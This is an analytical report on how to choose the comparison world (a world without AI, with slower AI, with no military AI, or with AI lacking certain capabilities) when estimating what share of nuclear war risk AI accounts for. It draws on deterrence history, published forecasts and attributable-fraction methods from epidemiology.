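# Choosing the no-AI baseline when estimating AI's share of nuclear war risk

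## What "AI's share of nuclear war risk" means

AI's share of nuclear war risk is the fraction of the probability of nuclear war that would disappear if artificial intelligence were absent or different in some stated way. Estimating it requires a probability of nuclear war for each of two worlds, only one of which will ever exist. The actual world is the future as people now expect it, with AI developing and spreading as forecast. The baseline is an imagined world with the stated change to AI. The share depends on both probabilities, but people can easily argue at length about the first without stating the baseline.

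### Deterrence, and the systems behind it

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines as preventing an attack by ensuring that retaliation would have unacceptable consequences for any aggressor. The threat is credible only if the victim could still retaliate after being attacked first. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) made this point against the common belief that owning the bomb was enough. One commentator had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even a bomber in a very strong shelter would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

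On this view, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a retaliatory force. It must run stably and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and dispersal. An opponent who can prevent the force from meeting any one of these requirements weakens deterrence. If both sides can meet all six, neither has much reason to strike first, a condition strategists call strategic stability. If one side expects to lose its weapons in an attack, it has a reason to use them early.

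Deterrence may not fully explain why there has been no nuclear war. Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), called the absence of nuclear war a stunning achievement, "or, if not achievement, what stunning good fortune." We can't tell from the record which it was. If the true risk had been a constant 1% a year, there would still have been about a 45% chance of eighty years without a nuclear war. So the actual world's risk is very uncertain even before considering AI.

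Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that the American version has about 250 separate systems. These detect launches, let the president confer with advisers, and carry orders to bombers, submarines and missile silos. Cortino and Murphy call the governing requirement "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order and must never launch without one or by accident. These two demands conflict because a change that makes launching quicker can also make a mistaken launch easier.

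Time is also short, because an intercontinental missile needs less than thirty minutes to reach its target. American warning centres try to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts the best-known failure of warning, in September 1983, when a Soviet system mistook sunlight passing through clouds for five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not report an attack because he thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new.

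### How AI could raise the risk, and lower it

Analysts describe several ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. It could speed up fighting and leave leaders less time to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the example of manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which could cut that time from 15–30 minutes to under 10. AI could help a state find and destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used, which is known as counterforce. It could make cyberattacks and deception more effective, including attacks on satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. And a government that fears falling permanently behind in AI may feel less secure and act more rashly. AI could also lower the risk by improving warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing to reduce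 false missile tracks, and methods for recognising when a faulty sensor has caused an alarm. Messmer adds that recognising an attack earlier could give leaders more time, and that AI may help verify treaties. It might also make communication more resilient between leaders and their forces, or between rival capitals.

The same kind of technology often appears on both sides of this list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of a roundtable with more than 60 participants, reports their view that uses of AI in nuclear command and control that add risk often have corresponding uses that could reduce it. For example, software that combines early-warning data might introduce errors, while better analysis of surveillance data might remove some.

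How much each pathway matters also depends on whose weapons it affects. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) judged in 2025 that key parts of the second-strike forces of technologically advanced states would probably remain survivable in the near term, while smaller arsenals such as those of Pakistan or North Korea might become more vulnerable. The pathways that directly involve nuclear systems may be fairly limited for now. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is a lower priority in the US Department of Defense than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Work on nuclear applications continues, for example in the cybersecurity of command systems.

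These are mostly arguments about mechanisms. They give reasons to expect AI to raise or lower the risk, but they don't measure by how much, so a longer list of dangers than of benefits doesn't establish that AI raises the risk on balance. Establishing that requires estimating the total risk both with and without AI.

### The attributable share

Let P1 be the probability of nuclear war in the actual world over some stated period, and P0 the probability of the same event, over the same period, in the baseline. The attributable share is

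$$\frac{P_1 - P_0}{P_1} = 1 - \frac{P_0}{P_1}.$$

The numerator, P1 − P0, is the absolute difference, which is the risk AI adds in percentage points. The share expresses that added risk as a fraction of the total risk. Some estimates start from cumulative hazard, the sum of the yearly risk rates, which is close to the probability when both are small.

Suppose two analysts agree that the actual world's risk of nuclear war is 6% (all numbers in this example are invented). One compares it with an imagined no-AI world where the risk is 4% and reports that AI accounts for one third of the risk. The other compares it with one where the risk is 5% and reports one sixth. The analysts might well agree on the risk in both imagined worlds. Their answers differ because they chose different worlds for comparison, so they are using "AI's share" to mean different things.

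| Actual world, P1 | Baseline, P0 | Absolute difference | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 2 points | 1/3 |
| 6% | 5% | 1 point | 1/6 |
| 6% | 7% | −1 point | −1/6 |
| 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2 points | 1/3 |
| 9% | 7% | 2 points | 2/9 |

*All values invented.*

The share in the third row is negative (−1/6). Here the baseline is more dangerous than the actual world, so AI lowers the risk on balance, perhaps because better warning outweighs AI's other effects. A negative share is a valid result, though it makes "share" a slightly misleading word, since a part of a whole can't be negative. The share can't exceed 1, which it reaches when the baseline has no risk, but it can fall well below −1 if the baseline is much more dangerous than the actual world.

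The share is also very sensitive to P0 when P1 is small. Changing P0 by one percentage point changes the share by about 17 points if P1 is 6%, and by 50 points if P1 is 2%. A forecaster could easily be off by one percentage point without noticing, because a nuclear war has never happened.

The fourth row has the same share as the first, but its absolute difference is a tenth as large. Someone deciding how much to spend on removing AI's contribution should consider that factor of ten, which the share doesn't show.

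The last row shows that AI's share can fall while the risk it adds stays the same. If a danger unrelated to AI added three points to both worlds in the first row, AI would still add two points, but its share would drop from a third to two ninths. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that AI had become safer. This could easily happen in practice. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up. Most of any risk this added presumably belongs in both P1 and P0, but a little probably depends on AI, which makes AI's dangers harder to separate from others than the formula suggests. SIPRI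 thinks that one driver of China's build-up is worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which it expects to become increasingly autonomous.

The share is a net figure, so it does not measure the fraction of nuclear wars that AI would cause. In the earlier example, the risk is 4% in the baseline and 6% in the actual world, which makes the share one third. That increase could arise if AI prevented wars worth one percentage point of the baseline's risk and caused new ones worth three (these numbers are also invented). Half of the actual world's risk, three points out of six, would then come from wars that would not have happened in the baseline. Even a share of zero is compatible with AI causing some wars, as long as it prevents as many. Someone choosing between the two worlds normally wants a net figure, but it is the wrong figure for someone asking which particular dangers to work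 on.

### Four families of baseline

"Without AI" can mean several things, and most of the plausible meanings fall into four families:

- In a world without advanced AI, the machine-learning systems of the deep-learning era, including general-purpose models and agents, are missing, while older computing and automation remain.
- In a world with slower AI progress, similar capabilities arrive, but later.
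- In a world that keeps AI out of military use, civilian AI develops as forecast and armed forces do without it.
- In a world where AI lacks particular capabilities, only certain named abilities are missing, such as the ability to track mobile missile launchers.

Each family removes a different set of pathways. For instance, keeping AI out of armed forces would remove AI targeting but leave much of the economic rivalry over AI, as well as civilian tools for making convincing fake images. The AI Frontiers essay notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated imagery online. So there is some reason to expect the four families to give different values of P0.

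### Why the event is war between states

The AI Frontiers essay concludes that AI makes it more likely that humans will start a nuclear war. It argues that governments are unlikely to let a machine decide by itself to launch, the scenario that public discussion often starts with, because political leaders would not surrender the most important decision of their lives, nobody has data from nuclear wars to train such a system on, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) also locates the danger in people, warning that current AI could amplify their blind spots and swamp them with information during a crisis.

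The argument about launch authority seems right, but AI can still influence a decision that a human formally controls. A president who makes the final decision based on a machine's assessment, with six minutes left, is still "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that states have no agreed definition of keeping a human in the loop, and describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control as well as conventional forces.

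On either view of the danger, estimating AI's share means treating AI as something that changes the probability of nuclear war between states. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) treats current and near-term systems this way, describing them as intermediate risk factors that can magnify dangers from known sources, including nuclear weapons. One of its examples is an AI arms race between two nuclear states that turns military and makes a first strike more likely. The paper traces such pathways but deliberately leaves aside their net effect, so it supports this framing but doesn't estimate AI's share.

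The comparison is also uninformative if an analyst counts only nuclear wars that an AI system starts. Such a war is impossible in a baseline without AI, so P0 is zero and the share is 100%, whether P1 is 6% or one in a million. The share can vary only if the event could happen in both worlds. If the event is any nuclear war between states, P1 includes wars that begin with an AI malfunction, and P0 covers all the ways a war could start without AI.

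## Settling the outcome, the period and what counts as AI

A nuclear war between states could involve one small weapon used against troops or thousands of warheads used against cities. Before choosing a baseline, an analyst has to specify which of these wars the estimate covers, over which years, and what technology "AI" refers to. Each choice can change AI's estimated share of the risk, even if nobody's view of AI's danger changes.

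### Which nuclear war

Published forecasts use very different thresholds. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, asked experts for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. They chose a high threshold because killing on that scale within minutes sets nuclear weapons apart, and because other researchers had paid more attention to preventing any nuclear use than to preventing the worst cases. They also thought the best policies for the two aims might differ.

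The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 exercise with 169 forecasters, used three thresholds for nuclear risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the medians for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. They put the chance by 2030 at 4% for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, 0.5% for nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity, and 0.001% for extinction or near-extinction. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the tournament's threshold for "catastrophe" is roughly 80 times the one in the survey by Williams and colleagues.

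A rarer outcome doesn't automatically have a different AI share. Let U be the probability that someone uses a nuclear weapon, and E the probability that the war then grows into a catastrophe. (The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study, also asks about use and escalation separately.) The probability of catastrophe is U × E, so

$$\text{share} = 1 - \frac{P_0}{P_1} = 1 - \frac{U_0}{U_1} \times \frac{E_0}{E_1}.$$

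If AI has no effect on escalation, E cancels and AI's share of the risk is the same for any nuclear use as for a catastrophe. Otherwise, the two shares differ. In the table below, the chance of nuclear use is 10% in the actual world and 8% in the baseline.

| Escalation chance, actual world | Escalation chance, baseline | AI's share of any nuclear use | AI's share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
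| 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 24% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

*All values invented.*

The second row might describe a world where AI speeds up fighting so much that leaders can't stop a war after the first explosion. The third might describe one where AI makes first use more likely but keeps communications working well enough for leaders to stop the war.

The way a war starts probably matters too. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues would quadruple their forecast of catastrophe if a state deliberately used a nuclear weapon before 2030, and triple it if a state did so because it mistakenly believed it was under attack. An accidental explosion that no leader ordered would leave the forecast about the same. These conditional forecasts partly reflect what such an event would reveal about the state of the world. Still, they suggest that if AI mainly caused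 accidental explosions, its share of "any detonation" could be substantial while its share of catastrophe stayed near zero. The word "hostile" in the definition excludes those accidents.

If the outcome is a war that threatens civilisation, the size of the arsenals matters. SIPRI judges that AI may endanger small arsenals sooner than large ones, which suggests that the wars AI adds might be disproportionately small. AI's share of the risk would then fall as the threshold rises. But this depends on whether a small war could cause a nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might bring. Some XPT forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

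Extinction is an awkward outcome to use when estimating AI's share of the risk. In a May 2025 report quoted by The Sociable, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, explored several ways AI might lead to nuclear use and found no plausible way for it to cause extinction by that route. If they are right, AI could still account for a good part of the risk of nuclear use, but the probability of extinction is so close to zero that dividing by it to get AI's share tells us very little.

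The threshold should depend on the decision being made. Any hostile detonation matters to someone working on the taboo against nuclear use, but someone planning for the survival of civilisation doesn't need to count most of them. The wording of a borrowed forecast also needs checking. The tournament's organisers deliberately avoided the phrase "nuclear war" so that their questions would cover terrorists, but an estimate of war between states excludes them.

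### How long a period

Extending the period raises the total risk, and it usually changes AI's share as well. To combine years, let H be the cumulative hazard, the sum of the yearly risk rates. The chance of getting through the whole period without a nuclear war is exp(−H), so

$$P = 1 - \exp(-H), \qquad H = -\ln(1 - P).$$

Hazards add across periods, so an analyst can subtract the hazard for one period from that for a longer one. The XPT's 13 nuclear experts gave medians of 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100 for the death of a tenth of humanity. These convert to hazards of 0.035 and 0.083. The difference, spread over fifty years, is about 0.1% a year, slightly less than the rate their answers imply for 2030 to 2050. So these few experts apparently didn't expect AI, or anything else, to make the second half of the century much more dangerous than the decades before it.

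As an invented example, suppose that the baseline hazard is 0.2% a year, and that AI adds 0.1% a year for twenty years and then nothing, because states have adapted to it. Over the twenty years, the cumulative hazard is 0.06 with AI and 0.04 without, so AI accounts for a third. Over seventy-five years, the figures are 0.17 and 0.15, and AI's share drops to 12%. If the dangerous capabilities arrived only after 2045, a longer period would raise the share instead. A share estimated to 2045 therefore can't be used as an estimate of the share to 2100. An end date also creates a problem for baselines in which AI arrives later rather than never, because some of the risk may then fall after that date.

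Over long periods, AI's share can also depend on whether it is measured as a fraction of hazard or of probability. In the seventy-five-year example, converting to probabilities first lowers the share only from 12% to 11%. But if the hazards were 3 with AI and 2 without it, AI would account for a third of the hazard and only 9% of the probability, because nuclear war would be very likely either way.

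A more basic reason to be wary of 2100 is that an estimate running that far can't easily set aside superintelligence, meaning AI that hopelessly outmatches humans. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War*, reported on workshops that looked ahead to 2040. They largely set superintelligence aside because it would make the world unrecognisable and either save or destroy humanity. The actual world in 2090 may differ from a world without AI in almost every respect, and it's hard to see how anyone could then estimate P0 with much confidence. A period ending in 2045 or 2050 avoids some of this difficulty.

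### Where AI begins

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Geist and Lohn quote this definition and add that the field's boundaries have shifted as computers changed people's idea of intelligence. Until the 1980s most researchers tried to reproduce human reasoning with explicit symbols and rules, whereas today's best-known systems are neural networks that learn from data. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, call rule-based programs "first wave" AI and point out that nuclear operations have relied on them for decades. Three Cold War systems show how much depends on whether rule-based programs count as AI.

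The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in September 1983 came from a computer algorithm. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet computers automatically processed the satellite data, produced a missile-attack warning and passed it up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff. Operators could also look at the satellite's picture, which didn't confirm a launch. An official commission reportedly traced the error to the software. Spotting a missile launch from orbit would take intelligence if a person did it, so under Minsky's definition an AI error caused the false alarm.

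The 1983 alarm may have been less dangerous than is commonly believed, and Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, and the most serious step the General Staff could have taken was to issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. Soviet procedure was then to wait for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. An analyst who adopts the wide definition of AI and treats 1983 as a war that AI nearly caused would therefore probably overstate AI's historical contribution.

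Perimeter, the Soviet system often called the "dead hand", is harder to classify. Drawing on interviews with former Soviet officers, Horowitz and colleagues describe a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors that leaders would switch on in a crisis. If the system detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the General Staff, it would wait fifteen minutes to an hour, then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. The officers could fire rockets that transmitted launch codes to the missile silos. Soviet planners discussed a version that would issue the order automatically, but Podvig reports that the leadership didn't support the idea enough and that the system never operated that way.

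Perimeter's logic is a few if-then rules, which hardly anyone would call AI today, but it replaced a judgement that officers would otherwise have had to make. It may also have made war less likely. The former officers say it was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning, since retaliation would follow even if they waited and were killed. Removing it from the baseline could therefore raise P0.

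The designers of the third system, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE), set out to use the AI of their day. The American military research agency DARPA began it in 1988 and by 1990 had moved it into a larger programme on machine intelligence. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland 2002), revising the American plan for nuclear war generally took eighteen months, and SAPE's designers wanted to do it in three days. They also wanted to cut the time for retargeting weapons from eight hours to three minutes, so that planners could redirect them during an attack. Geist and Lohn add that SAPE would have used expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to strike Soviet mobile missiles. That is counterforce, one of analysts' main worries about AI now. Since SAPE had the same purpose as the systems that worry them, a definition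 of AI that leaves it out does so because of its programming technique.

If all three systems count as AI, the no-AI world has to depart from ours by the early 1980s. The analyst must then work out how Soviet early warning would have functioned without automatic processing and how the arsenals would have developed over the following four decades. The task is harder if the definition covers all automation. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues think leaders were comfortable with this partly because automation could reportedly restore wartime targets in about ten seconds. Without automation, the two countries might never have taken this step.

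These are good reasons to start AI with the deep-learning era, as this report does unless it states another boundary. Older systems, and the risk of another alarm like the one in 1983, are then present both with and without AI. The boundary is still unclear for some systems. Agahi describes current American early-warning systems as semi-automated, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. A workable rule for such mixed systems is to remove only the parts that learn from data and assume that armed forces would replace them with the best available rule-based software or more analysts. Otherwise, one researcher might remove the whole warning system and another only its latest upgrade.

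### When the two worlds separate

Even with an agreed definition of AI, the no-AI baseline could branch from the actual world at different dates. Three natural choices are 2012, when a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the deep-learning boom; 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT; and today. Anything AI had already caused by the branch date is present in both worlds, so it doesn't count toward AI's share of the risk.

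AI has already affected nuclear forces and military operations. In 2015 Russian television revealed plans for a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn argue that progress in AI had only recently made the necessary autonomy possible. They attribute the project to Russian fears about American counterforce and missile defences, and say that Russia and China apparently believe the United States wants to use AI against their nuclear forces. Such beliefs can shape doctrine and procurement for decades, even if the feared capability never works. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) describes how the United States, Russia and China were all using AI in nuclear operations by 2023. In the 2026 war against Iran, as Agahi recounts, the American military used AI to identify potential targets,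 which greatly shortened the targeting process.

| Possible source of added nuclear risk | Branch in 2012 | Branch in 2022 | Branch today |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to the Russian drone revealed in 2015 | Counts | In both worlds | In both worlds |
| Other states' reactions to AI targeting in the 2026 war | Counts | Counts | In both worlds |
| Military AI adopted from now on | Counts | Counts | Counts |

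The same applies to the money governments and companies have put into AI, and to alliances that have formed or changed because of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the actual world's risk is 6%, and the baseline's risk is 4% if it branches off in 2012, 4.5% if in 2022 and 5% if today. AI's share is then a third, a quarter or a sixth. Later dates could instead give larger shares if AI's effects so far have been mostly stabilising. Someone deciding what to do now will usually want today's date, because no policy can undo the effects of the past fourteen years. The 2012 date suits a historian asking how much difference deep learning has made.

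If the imagined world separates from ours at an early date, such as 2012, it might have had a nuclear war by the end of 2026, even though the actual world has not. If the period starts now, P0 should therefore be the risk from now on in a version of that world that has also had no nuclear war so far. Otherwise the baseline includes fourteen extra years of risk, which makes AI look safer than it is.

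"Removing AI today" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that existing systems keep running while development stops, or that they vanish overnight. If they vanished, governments would keep their fears and doctrines but lose the tools, and forces that had come to depend on AI might be in some disarray. That disruption could itself be dangerous, so an analyst should state which version they mean.

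### Counting AI twice

The actual-world figure, P1, usually comes from a published forecast, and any serious forecast from the 2020s includes its author's expectations about AI. The XPT forecasters listed the effect of transformative AI among their uncertainties about nuclear risk. In a 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, experts with high estimates often mentioned new military technologies, and one of the policies they were asked about was a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command and control. So the survey's median expert forecast, 5% by 2045, is for a world with AI.

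Treating such a forecast as the risk without AI, then adding AI's contribution, counts that contribution twice and can make AI's share come out too low or too high. Suppose a forecast is 6%, of which AI contributes two percentage points (all the numbers here are invented). The correct baseline is 4% and AI's share is one third. An analyst who mistakes the 6% for the baseline adds two points, reports a total of 8%, and calculates a share of 2/8, or one quarter, which is too low. If the analyst instead compares the inflated 8% with a correct 4% baseline from another source, the share comes out at one half, which is too high.

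Forecasts can also include too little AI. The XPT closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and its participants may have expected much less from AI than people do now. An analyst can correct for this by adding the change in AI's estimated contribution to the old forecast. If a forecast of 4.5% included half a percentage point for AI, and the analyst now thinks AI contributes two points, the revised figure is 6%. Adding the full two points would give 6.5% and count the first half point twice. This correction is difficult in practice because forecasters rarely state how much of their figure is due to AI.

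Using a forecast from before deep learning as the baseline doesn't solve the problem. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, which Williams and colleagues convert to 0.68% a year. The XPT experts' 2022 figure for the death of a tenth of humanity is equivalent to about 0.11% a year. Taking the 1997 rate as P0 and the 2022 rate as P1 gives a share of about −5, which would mean that AI had greatly reduced the risk. Much of the gap between the rates presumably arises because the two forecasts cover different outcomes. Even if the outcomes matched, the comparison would attribute to AI the effects of everything else that changed between 1997 and 2022, including North Korea's nuclear weapons and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

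## How health and climate research choose a comparison world

To estimate how many deaths smoking causes, epidemiologists compare the actual population with an imagined one that differs only in how much people smoke. Climate scientists make a similar comparison for heatwaves. An analyst of nuclear risk can borrow a lot from both fields when specifying a baseline, but much less when estimating the probability of nuclear war under that baseline.

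### Attributable fractions and impact fractions

The population attributable fraction (PAF) is the proportion of cases of a disease that would not occur if nobody were exposed to a given risk factor. Suppose that a fraction p of people are exposed, that unexposed people have a risk r, and that exposure multiplies this risk by RR, the relative risk. The average risk is then r(1 + p(RR − 1)), and without exposure it would be r. Putting these two values into the share formula as P1 and P0 gives

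$$\text{PAF} = \frac{p(RR-1)}{1+p(RR-1)}.$$

Since r cancels, an epidemiologist needs to know only how common the exposure is and how much it multiplies the risk, not the absolute risk.

The potential impact fraction (PIF) compares the actual distribution of exposure with any alternative, including one where people are merely less exposed. Ezzati, Vander Hoorn and colleagues, in *Comparative Quantification of Mortality and Burden of Disease*, give a version for a risk factor with several levels:

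$$\text{PIF} = \frac{\sum_i p_i RR_i - \sum_i p'_i RR_i}{\sum_i p_i RR_i}.$$

Here p_i is the fraction of people now at exposure level i, and p′_i is the fraction at that level in the alternative. If everyone in the alternative has zero exposure, the formula reduces to the one above. The general version suits most AI estimates better, because many of the baselines people care about contain less AI or different AI, rather than none.

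These calculations are valid only if the exposure is related to the outcome, the measurements are unbiased, and reducing the exposure leaves other risk factors unchanged (Ogbo, Page and colleagues, 2018, *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*). The last condition is hard to accept for AI, because a world without it would probably have different military budgets and rivalries, and some of those differences would affect the risk of nuclear war.

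Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. Ezzati and colleagues give the example of a child who dies of pneumonia but would have survived with less indoor smoke, or with better nutrition, so the death counts toward both causes. Similarly, some nuclear wars might not happen without both a territorial crisis and a fear of losing one's missiles that AI had made worse. Removing either would prevent those wars. So if AI's share of the total risk is 40%, everything else could still account for more than 60%.

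The harm from one factor also depends on the other dangers present. Powles, Zatonski and colleagues (2005), in *The contribution of leading diseases and risk factors to excess losses*, found that high cholesterol caused over three times as much disease per person in a group of eastern European countries, including Russia and Ukraine, as in western Europe, although average cholesterol was no higher in the eastern group. In standard epidemiological models, causes multiply each other's effects, so cholesterol does more damage where people already have a high risk of heart disease.

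If AI works like this, its share could stay constant while the risk it adds grows. If AI multiplied the risk of nuclear war by 1.5 (an invented figure), it would add two percentage points to a baseline of 4% and four to a baseline of 8%, but its share would be a third in both cases. If AI instead added a fixed two points, its share would drop from a third to a fifth as the baseline doubled. An analyst who wants to update an old share after a treaty collapses therefore needs to judge whether AI's effect adds to other dangers or multiplies them.

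### Four alternatives to the present

Researchers haven't always chosen their comparison deliberately. Ezzati and colleagues point out that estimates of injuries due to occupational hazards used to have an implicit baseline of "no work", because they came from registries meant to record every injury at work, avoidable or not. An analyst who attributed to AI every crisis in which an AI system played some part would make a similar mistake.

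In *On the comparable quantification of health risks* (1999), Murray and López proposed a more systematic approach. They called the choice of alternative "the critical step" and identified four possible alternatives. The definitions in the table follow *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* and, for the cost-effective minimum, *Societal costs of air pollution-related health hazards*. The AI counterparts are illustrations.

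| Alternative | Definition | Health example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum risk | The exposure with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone could achieve it | Nobody smokes | Whatever amount and mix of AI makes nuclear war least likely |
| Plausible minimum risk | An exposure that is imaginable, but not necessarily likely or feasible soon | Everyone boils and filters their drinking water and washes their hands with soap | Every nuclear state verifiably keeps AI out of nuclear targeting and launch decisions |
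| Feasible minimum risk | The lowest exposure that some comparable population has reached | Smoking falls to the rate in the comparable country that smokes least | Every nuclear state adopts the limits on military AI that the most cautious one already observes |
| Cost-effective minimum risk | The exposure that would remain after every cost-effective measure | Smoking falls as far as taxes and other worthwhile measures can bring it | States adopt all the testing and crisis-communication measures that are worth their cost |

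Murray and López recommended the plausible minimum, but the Global Burden of Disease study, the largest project of this type, uses the theoretical minimum. Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues (2016) explain this in *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*. According to Ezzati and colleagues, the main advantage of the theoretical minimum is that researchers can apply it consistently across risk factors. This consistency matters when ranking tobacco against air pollution, and it would matter if someone wanted to rank AI against missile defence as a source of nuclear risk, but it matters much less for an estimate of AI alone.

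A more demanding baseline generally gives a larger share. Wolf, Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of disease attributable to unsafe drinking water, sanitation, and hygiene*, used the United Nations' development targets as their baseline. They note that this baseline yields a larger burden of disease than a lower standard of service does, although data on the health effects of the higher standard are harder to find. An AI estimate may well face the same trade-off, since there is least evidence about the baselines furthest from the present.

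Ogbo and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison world can change an estimate. They used Nigerian surveys from 1999 to 2013 to study why 84% of infants under six months were not exclusively breastfed. They estimated that eliminating four of the factors they examined (low maternal education, few or no antenatal visits, birth at home, and birth without a health professional) would have removed 52.8% of cases. They then estimated the effect of changes that earlier interventions and trends suggested were feasible, such as cutting the proportion of mothers with no antenatal visits from 22% to 5%, and home births by 15%. These changes would have removed 10.5% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.4% to 24.7%, so they couldn't rule out that the feasible changes would have no effect.

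The calculation for home births alone shows where the gap comes from. Ogbo and colleagues put exposure at 40.3% and the relative risk at 1.59, so the attributable fraction is 0.238/1.238, or about 19% of cases. Reducing home births by 15% would prevent 15% of those, or about 3% of all cases. Their published figures, from simulations, are 18.8% and 2.8%. The relative risk looks too high, because 75% of infants born in health facilities in their data were not exclusively breastfed, and a risk of 75% can't rise by more than a third. The 1.59 is probably an odds ratio, which exaggerates the relative risk when an outcome is this common, so both percentages are probably too large. But the feasible change would still prevent 15% of the attributable cases, whatever their correct number.

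The comparison also depends on when exposure changes. Forouzanfar and colleagues distinguish attributable burden, the current disease that different exposure in the past would have prevented, from avoidable burden, the future disease that changing exposure now would prevent. Someone who stopped smoking today would still have some of the risk from earlier years. Similarly, a baseline that removes AI from today onward still includes AI's past effects, so comparing the actual world with it gives something close to AI's avoidable burden.

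### Whether AI resembles smoking or blood pressure

For smoking, zero is the obvious baseline because it is achievable and has the lowest risk. People cannot live with zero blood pressure, so Ezzati and colleagues used a population with an average systolic pressure of 115 mmHg. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, give 120 mmHg as the optimal level and describe the choice of minimum as an often underappreciated part of these studies. Rodgers, Ezzati and colleagues (2004), in *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, note that some exposures cannot physically be reduced to zero. No policy could remove every particle from outdoor air, for example, so they used the lowest levels observed in real populations.

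Whether zero is a possible baseline for AI depends partly on how AI is defined. If AI means systems from the deep-learning era, zero is at least possible, because armed forces operated without them until recently. If it covers all automation, zero seems as unrealistic as a blood pressure of zero, because no early-warning network could process its satellite data without automation. A baseline that starts today may also have a minimum above zero, as air pollution does. Governments could stop buying AI systems, but nobody can recall models that people around the world have already downloaded.

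But even if zero AI is possible, it may not have the lowest risk, because some uses of AI could make nuclear war less likely. Alcohol is probably the closest health parallel. Powles and colleagues describe how researchers kept zero as the default baseline for alcohol even though they estimated that drinking protected against vascular disease in some regions, including western Europe. The researchers subtracted the estimated benefits from the harms to get a net effect. A no-AI baseline also measures a net effect, so AI's share of the risk can be negative.

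If the baseline is the theoretical minimum, AI's share of the risk can't be negative, whatever the evidence. By definition, no other exposure has a lower risk, so the baseline risk (P0) can't exceed the risk with AI as it is (P1). An analyst who uses "no AI" and "the safest possible AI" interchangeably is confusing two baselines, and only "no AI" allows for the finding that AI lowers the risk on balance.

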